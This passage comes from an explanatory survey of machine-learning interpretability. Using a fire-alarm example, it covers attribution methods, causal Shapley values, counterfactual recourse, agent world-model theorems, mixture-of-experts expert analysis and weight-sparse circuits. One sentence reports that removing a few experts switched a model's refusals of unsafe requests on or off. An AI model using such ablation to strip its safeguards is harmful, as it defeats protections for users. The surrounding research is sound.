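| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The best method differs even among transformers, and the researchers could not explain why. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right form relied on the subject to do so. If the model relied on another word instead, the test would penalize a method that correctly showed this.

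Mamba, a newer architecture for sequences, needed another set of rules. It reads a text in order and updates a hidden state h at each step:

- h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t
- y_t = C_t h_t

The matrices A, B and C depend on the input, so the input affects what the model keeps. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places where the simple backward pass fails to conserve relevance: this state update, an activation function, and a gate that multiplies two signals. The method treats the matrices as constants, along with the part of the activation function that scales its input. At the gate, it treats half of the product as constant, which prevents relevance from doubling.

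They measured faithfulness by removing parts of an input in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and comparing how the output fell in each case. On photographs, their method scored 4.7, against 2.5 for LRP without the new rules and about 0 for gradients multiplied by the inputs. Without the rule for the state update, their method's score fell to 0.1. The general idea of relevance propagation therefore carries over between network architectures, but somebody has to work out and test the rules for each new component.

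### When one input causes another

So far we have varied the alarm's inputs as if they were unrelated. Suppose instead that heat causes smoke, so that smoke := heat, and that the alarm uses only smoke and test. It sounds if there is smoke and test mode is off. Heat and test each have a probability of 1/2, and we want to explain why the alarm sounds when smoke and heat are present and test mode is off. The average output is 1/4, so the scores must add up to 3/4.

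Marginal Shapley values are calculated by changing only the numbers that the model receives, so heat scores 0 because the model doesn't use it. Heskes and colleagues propose causal Shapley values, in which fixing an input is an intervention in the world and changes whatever depends on it. Fixing heat at 1 therefore also produces smoke. If we fix heat first, the average output rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If we fix it after test but before smoke, the average rises from 1/2 to 1. If smoke is already fixed, heat adds nothing. Heat comes first in two of the six orders and between test and smoke in one, so its score is 2/6 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/6.

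| Method | Heat | Smoke | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Causal | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| Causal, causes always fixed before effects | 1/3 | 0 | 5/12 |

Heat's score under the causal method is entirely an indirect effect, because heat acts only through smoke. The method in the last row gives the root cause all the credit for that effect. Heskes and colleagues think this may match how people assign blame in a chain of events, but they point out that declaring that one input precedes another can sharply change the scores even when the first has no effect on the second.

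Conditional Shapley values instead use the average output in cases where we observe the fixed values, without intervening. In this example they give the same scores as the symmetric causal method. If smoke caused heat instead, we could still infer smoke from observing heat, so heat would keep its conditional score of 1/6. But producing heat with a hairdryer would not create smoke, so heat's causal score would be 0.

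The marginal score is the right one for finding out whether the model uses its heat input. The conditional score measures how much learning that there is heat changes the output we expect from the model, and the causal score measures how much producing heat would change the output. Janzing and others defend marginal values because an algorithm's inputs are distinct from the things in the world they describe. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values ignore root causes. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, and marginal values give two days at 13 degrees the same explanation even if one is in winter, when that is warm, and the other in autumn, when it is cool.

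Both positions are reasonable for different purposes, but a causal score above 0 could mislead someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden input, such as a person's religion. Causal scores also require a causal diagram, which none of the alarm's predictive versions contains, and their accuracy depends on the accuracy of that diagram.

Closely related inputs cause another problem. If smoke and heat always occur together, one trained model may rely on smoke and another on heat, with equal accuracy. An accurate ranking of the inputs would put smoke above heat for the first model and heat above smoke for the second. Any single ranking used for both models must be wrong about at least one of them or leave smoke and heat unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, and a computer has checked the proof.

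### What the scores can't guarantee

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, they prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing if a method has two common properties, completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

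A model with a single input shows why this is a problem. Suppose a sensor reports a smoke density between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and two networks turn it into a warning level. Network A's warning level equals the density. Network B's is 0 up to a density of 0.25, rises steadily to 1 at 0.5, and then falls steadily to 0.5 at a density of 1. Both networks have an average warning level of 0.5, and both give 0.75 at a density of 0.75. Completeness therefore requires the same score for both at that density, 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, even though slightly more smoke would raise A's warning level and lower B's.

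With more inputs, we can use linearity to repeat this construction for each of them. The theorem requires the model class to be flexible enough to contain such pairs, and ReLU networks of moderate size are. It also requires some of the baseline cases to lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. The score then depends on the model's behaviour outside that range, as B's score depends on its behaviour below 0.5. Trees have the same problem, because a large enough tree can produce similar pairs with steps instead of slopes. Linear models aren't affected in the same way, because a linear formula has the same slope everywhere.

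The gradient does distinguish the two networks, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. It is correct by definition for very small changes but can be wrong for larger ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. In the example, running both networks at a density of 0.76 is enough to tell them apart.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a class, so attributions may be more reliable on the particular trained networks people use them on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues provide some support for this, since their scores did predict the effects of removing text from language models. However, they had checked their scores against actual removals, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average over a family of polynomial models and in experiments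 on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't limited to specially constructed cases.

Another reply is that Shapley values were only meant to divide up the difference between an output and the average output. That defends the formula, but not the common practice of using it to predict the effect of a change. Running the model directly works well for testing a few specific changes, but not for finding the minimum change in a large network, which the complexity results show is hard.

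## What a causal model explains that a predictor does not

Running a model on changed inputs shows how the model would respond, but not what would happen in the kitchen if somebody made those changes. Working out the latter requires claims about the kitchen, such as the first two equations of the alarm's structural causal model: smoke := fire or toast, and heat := fire or oven.

### Three levels of questions

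Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. The first level is association, which covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another. The second is intervention, which covers what would happen if we set a variable ourselves. The third is counterfactuals, which cover what would have happened, given what actually did, if a variable had been different.

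The question "How likely is the alarm to sound without smoke?" has a different answer at each level. Suppose test mode stays off, and fire, a hot oven and burnt toast occur independently, 10%, 10% and 20% of the time respectively.

- Association, P(alarm | smoke = 0): We look into the kitchen and see no smoke. There is therefore no fire, and only a hot oven could set off the alarm, so the probability is 10%.
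- Intervention, P(alarm | do(smoke = 0)): Somebody runs a fan that keeps all smoke away from the detector. This tells us nothing about fires, so the alarm sounds if there is a fire or a hot oven, with a probability of 1 − 0.9 · 0.9 = 19%.
- Counterfactual: The alarm has just sounded, with smoke but no heat. If the fan had been running, the probability would have been 0.

*Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) describes the three steps for calculating a counterfactual. The first, abduction, infers the exogenous values from what happened. There was no heat, so there was no fire and no hot oven, and the smoke must have come from toast. The second, action, replaces the equation for smoke with `smoke := 0`. The third, prediction, runs the equations again with the inferred values. Heat is still 0, so the equation for the alarm becomes `(0 or 0) and not 0`, which equals 0.

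According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), questions about association need only an ordinary Bayesian network, questions about intervention need a network whose arrows are causal, and counterfactual questions need the deterministic equations. Even perfect experiments may not determine these equations. Suppose a siren works on half of all days, whichever of two batteries is in it. Perhaps the wiring fails on half of the days, or perhaps battery A works only on damp days and battery B only on dry ones. Trying one battery each day gives the same success rates either way. But if A failed today, B would also have failed if the wiring was the cause, and would have worked if the weather was. The success rates alone therefore leave the probability that B would have worked, given that A failed, anywhere between 0 and 1. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) is about calculating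 such ranges.

### Two meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why the alarm sounded may want an explanation of the device's output ("there was smoke and test mode was off") or of the event in the kitchen ("the toast burnt"). The rule list, the tree, the perceptron and the transformer don't represent toast, so they can support only the first explanation.

Adding more inputs wouldn't necessarily help. A model trained to predict fire from smoke would learn from the kitchen's records that the probability of fire is about 36% when there is smoke. The smoke explains why the model gave that number, but it did not cause the fire. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that standard machine learning models can generally answer only observational questions. This applies to short decision trees as well as transformers.

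A network is also a causal system. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that we know all the causal relationships between a network's components, yet walking through the operations does not answer the questions people have. We could write the alarm's MLP as a structural causal model with one equation for D and one for the output. Setting D to 1 would then tell us how the network behaves, but nothing about toast. This would be useful for testing whether the network implements a simpler model.

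### Advice on what to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would change the output, and one version gives the smallest such change. These explanations work for any model class, but treating them as advice is risky.

In the earlier kitchen example, heat causes smoke, and the alarm uses only smoke and test mode. If the alarm sounds when there is heat and smoke, and nobody may touch the test switch, the counterfactual explanation is "remove the smoke". But if somebody briefly opens a window, the smoke will come back because the heat causing it remains. The causal model shows that cooling the room removes both heat and smoke. With the usual alarm, which also responds to heat, two inputs would have to change, but cooling the room would still be enough.

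*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates this point with a loan. Recourse means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. In the example, a bank grants a loan if salary + 5 · balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. Counterfactual explanations would suggest raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000.

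But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that balance := 0.3 · salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. We can work out the effect of a raise in the same three steps as before:

- Abduction: 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, so U is $2,500.
- Action: Set the salary to $85,000.
- Prediction: The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the score becomes $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000.

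A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, not the $25,000 given by the explanation based on salary alone. Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. In another of their examples, the advice is to move a rice field uphill to increase the yield, but the higher field is also colder, so the predicted yield may not rise.

The right calculation also depends on how someone makes the change. An applicant who borrows money from family and keeps saving adds to the balance without breaking its link to salary, whereas a farmer who builds a heated greenhouse breaks the link between altitude and temperature. Some variables, such as a credit score, can change only through their causes, so advice to change them directly is useless.

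Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky, following the explanation based on inputs would have meant waiting six years. Under their method, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they counted as 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the older approach required on average 39% more effort when the predictor was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These reductions hold only if the causal model is right, and the researchers had fitted its equations by linear regression to a diagram they assumed. They acknowledge that people rarely know the true model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that recourse can't be guaranteed without the full causal model, and a method that needs only the diagram and finds advice that works with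 high probability.

### Smoke, heat and actual causes

An actual cause is something that made the difference in a particular case. A simple test is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test gives a strange result when smoke and heat are both present and either alone would set off the alarm. Neither counts as a cause, because the other would have set off the alarm anyway.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with such cases. In Halpern's later version, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

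- The facts and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while we hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the set is enough.

Smoke and heat together are therefore a cause of the alarm, and so is the fact that test mode was off. The original version also lets us hold other variables at values they did not have, subject to further conditions. If we hold heat at 0, the alarm depends on smoke, so smoke counts as a cause by itself. Heat does too, by the same reasoning with smoke held at 0. If one fire produced both, the fire is a cause under either version, because without it there would have been neither smoke nor heat.

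We can also apply the definition to the steps inside a device, where two models of the same function can differ in what causes the output. When there is smoke and heat, the alarm's rule list stops at "if smoke, sound" and never reaches the rule for heat. If we remove the smoke but keep the heat rule unapplied, as it actually was, the alarm stays silent. Smoke is therefore a cause and heat is not. The perceptron adds smoke and heat into one total, so in that model they are a cause only together. Sufficient reasons and Shapley values can't reveal this difference, because they are the same for every model of the function.

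### Choosing the diagram and explaining it

All of these answers depend on the arrows, and data often fit several sets of arrows. Suppose records show that once we know whether there is smoke, learning whether there is a fire tells us nothing more about whether the alarm sounds. Three diagrams fit this pattern:

- fire → smoke → alarm
- fire ← smoke ← alarm
- fire ← smoke → alarm

An experiment can distinguish the three diagrams, although no number of additional records of the same kind can. Fanning away the smoke would silence the alarm but leave the fire burning under the first diagram, put out the fire but leave the alarm sounding under the second, and stop both under the third. Common sense also rules out the second and third diagrams, but it is less help with genes or economic variables, for which people most want causal models.

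*Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* discusses methods for extracting causal equations from predictive models. According to the paper, these methods will probably often miss hidden common causes or produce wrong diagrams, even when the model predicts well. It treats the extracted diagrams as a starting point for explanations.

Even a correct causal network can be hard to explain when it is large. One approach is to find the most probable explanation, which is the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables. If we hear the alarm and know only that test mode is off, the most probable explanation is "burnt toast, no fire, no hot oven", with a probability of 46%. But if the model distinguishes three equally common kinds of bread, the explanation for each kind has a probability of only 15%. A fire alone and a hot oven alone, at 20% each, then become the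 most probable explanations, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. In a network with 100 variables, every complete combination may be extremely unlikely.

Other methods therefore mention only a few variables and rank them by how much more likely they make the evidence. The alarm is 5.3 times as likely with burnt toast as without it, and 3.6 times as likely with a fire as without one. Another approach removes one piece of evidence at a time to see how much the conclusion changes. This can help explain a pattern that people find confusing, in which learning of one cause makes another less likely. Hearing the alarm raises the probability of a fire from 10% to 28%, and learning that the toast burnt brings it back to 10%. The arrows alone don't show these numbers, so large Bayesian networks need explanations computed afterwards, much as neural networks do.

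### Agents that must have learned a causal model

A predictor might learn something equivalent to causal equations even if none are written into it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that this must happen under certain conditions. Their agent knows which intervention has changed its environment before it makes a decision. If it chooses optimally for all such interventions and random mixtures of them, its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all variables that affect its goal, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments.

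In a simplified example, an agent bets on whether the kitchen is hot without being able to look. With probability p, somebody heats the kitchen, and otherwise somebody removes the smoke with a fan. The fan leaves the probability of heat at 19%, so the kitchen is hot with probability p + (1 − p) · 0.19. An optimal agent switches its bet from "cold" to "hot" when this probability reaches one half, at p ≈ 38%. Anyone who observes the value of p at which the agent switches can calculate the 19%. An agent that treated removing smoke like seeing no smoke would use 10% instead, switch at p ≈ 44%, and bet wrongly when p is between about 38% and 44%.

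If the agent is only nearly optimal, its choices reveal an approximate causal model, which may miss weak causal links. The theorem has a strong requirement, that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as in a bet or a diagnosis. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

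Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Their world model is a table of the probabilities P that an action in one state leads to another state. To recover an entry, they make the agent choose between two goals. For instance, a robot has to run a fan 100 times and must commit in advance to "it clears the smoke at most k times" or "more than k times". If its choice switches at about k = 70, the fan works about 70% of the time. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error of the recovered probability is at most

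√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, that is 0.25 for goals with 10 steps and 0.07 for goals with 100. The proof assumes that the environment is finite and fully observed by the agent, that its rules stay the same, and that every state can be reached from every other. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still worked well on average when the agent failed completely at some goals. But the paper also proves that agents whose goals cover only the next step need no world model.

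This world model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. If each state of the kitchen includes both smoke and heat, the table usually doesn't determine which causes the other at a given moment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Two papers from 2026 weakened the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that choose partly at random and don't see the whole environment, and showed that the theorem needs far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required good performance only on average over a set of test goals. It also proved that even a perfect table of the effects of actions doesn't generally determine the answers to counterfactual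 questions. With the siren, for example, we can know how often each battery works without knowing whether B would have worked on a day when A failed.

### World models in language models

These theorems don't directly cover a language model trained to predict text, since nobody has shown that such a model performs well across all the required interventions or goals. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that a model learns correlations from passive text, whereas a model that predicts the results of actions has a form better suited to causal reasoning. The paper concedes that such a model can also learn false causal relationships from purely observational data. Text also describes many experiments and their results, and developers train some language models further by letting them act with software tools, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems.

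Researchers have therefore examined the models' internal activations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) treats a language model as containing a world model if a property of the world can be recovered from its activations and those activations also affect its predictions. The best-known example is a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, and when they changed it, the predicted legal moves changed to match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Yuan and Søgaard found similar board representations in larger and more recent models. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models represent object positions, and tests whether the models use those representations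 by changing them.

This evidence shows that language models can represent a state of the world and use it, but not that they represent the causal equations that determine how one state leads to the next. The kitchen's causal model provides those equations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models failed at causal reasoning over several steps and did worse when the structure of a problem changed. Those studies tested older models, so they may understate what current ones can do.

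Knowing that an agent must contain a causal model also doesn't mean we can read it. Richens and Everitt suggest that we can extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently capable and robust controller. But their procedure starts with a list of the environment's variables and observes the agent's choices under many interventions on them, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't locate the model in the weights, and it applies to any kind of agent, including one that consists of an enormous rule list. For 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered table has 2,000 entries. A kitchen described by 30 yes-or-no properties has about a billion states, so its table would have more than 10¹⁸ entries for each action, and somebody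 would still have to find the few equations that summarise them.

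## Whether dividing a network into parts makes it easier to understand

Nobody can read a network with billions of weights as a whole. If it consists of separate parts, people may be able to understand it one part at a time, as with the modular fire alarm, in which part A combines the detectors and part B takes account of test mode. A model is modular if it passes two tests:

- Somebody can state the job of each part without describing the other parts.
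- Little information passes between the parts.

A wiring diagram isn't enough to apply these tests. Suppose the alarm's two parts are small neural networks, trained together and connected by one wire that can carry any voltage. Part A receives all three inputs. Training could make it send D + 0.5 · test, where D is "smoke or heat" as before. Part B could then sound the alarm only if the voltage is close to 1, and not use its own connection to the test switch. This gives the right output in all eight cases, but the wire now carries the test signal as well as D. If the eight cases are equally likely, it carries 1.81 bits of information, compared with 0.81 for D alone.

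The diagram still shows two boxes and one wire. But if a technician replaces part A with one that sends only D, the alarm will sound during tests, because part B doesn't check the switch. Leakage in concept bottleneck models is the same problem.

### Parts that people build in

Neural module networks, developed around 2016 to answer questions about images, had parts whose jobs people chose. For "What colour is the dog?", the system connected a part for finding dogs to a part for naming colours. But if training rewards only correct answers, the dog-finding part can also pass on other information about the picture, like part A of the alarm. People also need to know in advance which jobs a task requires, and nobody has a list of those jobs for language in general.

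Mixture-of-experts transformers have built-in parts without assigned jobs. Each layer has several smaller MLPs, the experts, in place of one large MLP, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the usual formulas. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix, which produces a score h_i for each expert, and turns the scores into weights:

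g_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j)

Only the k experts with the highest weights run, and the layer adds up their outputs E_i(x):

y = Σ_{i chosen} g_i · E_i(x)

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each layer and runs four per token, while a smaller model, OLMoE-1B-7B, runs eight of 64. Developers use this design mainly because the experts that don't run use no computation. Experts in the same layer don't exchange information, but each one that runs adds a full-length vector to the residual stream, which all later layers can read. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that little information passes between parts in different layers, or that an expert has a function people can describe.

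### What the experts specialise in

The developers of Mixtral, an early mixture-of-experts language model, reported in 2024 that they saw no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. However, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that single neurons inside experts predicted concepts better than neurons in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. The results were best for models that ran a small share of their experts. Part of this lead may come from the search method, which picked the best result from every expert in every layer. OLMoE, for example, has 1,024 experts to choose from, and the researchers tested each one only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

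Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert added the most to the residual stream, and it wrote a one-sentence label. One expert in OLMoE's last layer, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. Another model then used the label to predict whether the expert was active in each of 20 new passages, 10 active and 10 not. Most labels got an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of "active" predictions that are right with the share of active passages the model identifies.

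To check that the experts affect the output, the researchers wrote sentences in which one word should activate an expert, which should then make another word more likely. For most sentences, the expert was the largest contributor in its layer to the expected word, or at least among the top eight. Since OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, being in the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran. On sentences written for other experts, the expert did not run in 80% of cases, but an average expert does not run for 87.5% of tokens. The test therefore supports the claim that experts run when their labels fit, but it is weak evidence that they don't run otherwise.

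Lasy and colleagues disagree that one label is enough to describe an expert. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into 16.6 groups on average if the features were unrelated. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so an expert's features are somewhat related but cover many subjects. For example, one expert responded to instructions in the programming languages C and C++, and also to herbs and spices.

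They suggest two reasons for such combinations. First, subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, as with features in superposition. Second, developers usually penalise a router during training if it gives some experts much more work than others, so when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to avoid the penalty.

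The high scores in the earlier study depend partly on how Herbst and colleagues tested the labels. With 10 active and 10 inactive passages, somebody who always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 active and 85 inactive passages, so always answering "yes" scores only 0.26. They also accepted a match only if the context fitted the label.

| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
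|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest outputs (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Many separate features (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The two studies also address somewhat different questions. A label based on an expert's largest outputs can describe those outputs correctly but not apply to most of the tokens the expert processes. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, and reports narrow specialisations that people can describe, with only a few experts covering several unrelated themes. This clearer result could be due to the larger number of experts or to the different method, which describes experts by the features of the layer's output rather than by the tokens the router sends them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026)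 gives the dispute as a reason to study neurons within and across experts.

Experts can be useful units for changing a model even if each one has no single function. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding performance. In other work they cite, removing a few experts switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off. These results show that the experts contribute to the behaviour, but the same experts may also have other functions.

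### Interventions that change which experts run

Routing complicates experiments that change an activation and measure the effect. Suppose a layer has a smoke expert and a heat expert and runs only the one with the higher score. The scores are 0.6 for smoke and 0.5 for heat, so the smoke expert runs. If a researcher increases the heat signal and the heat expert's score rises to 0.7, the heat expert runs instead. The change in the output has two causes, the stronger heat signal and the switch to another expert. The researcher can separate them by repeating the experiment with the smoke expert kept selected.

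A tiny change in the input can make the output of a mixture-of-experts network jump, because the router may drop an expert that was still contributing a lot and replace it with one that produces something quite different. Gradients don't reveal such a jump because they measure how the output changes while the same experts keep running. Neurons in ordinary ReLU networks also switch on and off, but a ReLU's output is zero at the point where it switches, so the network's output changes gradually.

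In a real model, a change in an early layer travels along the residual stream and can affect every later router. In gpt-oss-20b, each router picks one of 35,960 possible sets of four experts. Lasy and colleagues suggest that these sets, or the full sequence of experts that process a token across the layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts.

### Training with very few connections

People can also let the parts form during training, while limiting the network to few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that the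 network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they attached an on/off switch to each neuron and to each point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Turning a switch off fixed the value at that point at its average over the training text. They then searched for the smallest set of active points, or nodes, that still solved the task well enough. The edges of the circuit are the nonzero weights between these nodes.

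One task was to close a string of text. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit does this in two steps:

- Two neurons in the first MLP respond to quotation marks. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

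The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It passes both tests for modularity, at least on this task, because each neuron's function can be described in one clause and only two numbers pass from the MLP to the head. However, the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and some of its nodes have different functions in other kinds of text.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Extra tokens lower the average, so the model could mistake a long nested list for a single list. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10 tokens. As the researchers predicted, the full model failed to close long nested lists properly. Dense models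 of similar ability made the same mistake. Reading a circuit can therefore reveal a weakness that would be hard to guess from the model's usual outputs.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that was about equally good at predicting code. At any given level of performance on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

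Because of this drawback, the researchers also tried using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which convert the activations at each stage of the dense model into those of the sparse model and back. Training rewarded correct output even when a computation switched from one model to the other partway through. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble the signal for a single one, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

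### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit might solve the task differently from the full model. Jacob Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits in two of the three tasks, and some did in the third. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a phrase with "is" if it contained a man's name and "when" if it contained a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

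He also pruned a model on sentences with two names, in which the right pronoun, "him" or "her", referred to the first person. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. On sentences in which both people had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second method. Yet many of the pruned circuits, though small and accurate on the task, were nearly always wrong on such sentences and therefore misdescribed the model.

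Drori blames the pruning procedure, and says his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. He also set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, which made his circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. A reply to his post explains that pruning can go wrong when a search can remove many nodes at once, because it can pick nodes whose effects cancel out in just the way needed to get the right answer. The reply suggests removing random or deliberately unfavourable combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, because a faithful circuit should keep working whichever of them are missing.

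Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes that the unpruned model then made, which is better evidence for the circuit than its size. Predicting mistakes is a good test for other circuits too, because a circuit that merely fits the original task would often fail it.

### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each weight matters, without using pruning. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to describe those places, for example "the token is `import` or `from`".

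To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For example, if removing the weight increases the model's average error by 0.0010, and restoring it at the described places leaves an increase of 0.0001, the description recovers 90% of the effect. A good description had to recover at least 75% and apply to no more than half of all tokens, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The strictest version of the test required good average scores on ten new samples of text.

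| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two models trained on simple stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Among 10,000 weights, the dense model would have about 150 with a reliable description and 9,850 without one. In the sparse model, about 9,800 of the 10,000 would be zero, and about 19 of the other 200 would have a reliable description. The sparse model therefore has fewer weights with a reliable description, but it leaves only about 180 nonzero weights without one, compared with 9,850 in the dense model.

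Some of the unexplained weights may still have a simple purpose, because the descriptions could easily refer to nearby tokens but not to whether a phrase is about a person or whether a string is still open. A description that passes shows when a weight matters but not what the weight contributes to the computation.

### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons can be active, without restricting the weights. Each MLP in the main model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the highest values stay active for each token. This resembles a mixture of 8,192 experts with one neuron each.

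They had a language model describe 100 random neurons and then use the descriptions to tell active examples from inactive ones. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the expected next word at least 95% of the probability it had in the full model. The median circuit had 12 neurons. This method of finding circuits also removes everything outside the circuit, so Drori's concerns may apply to it.

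Because people know this model's parts, they can use it to test tools for finding parts in other models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one of the model's MLPs and compared the directions it found with those the neurons write. The average similarity was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.

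### Looking for parts after training

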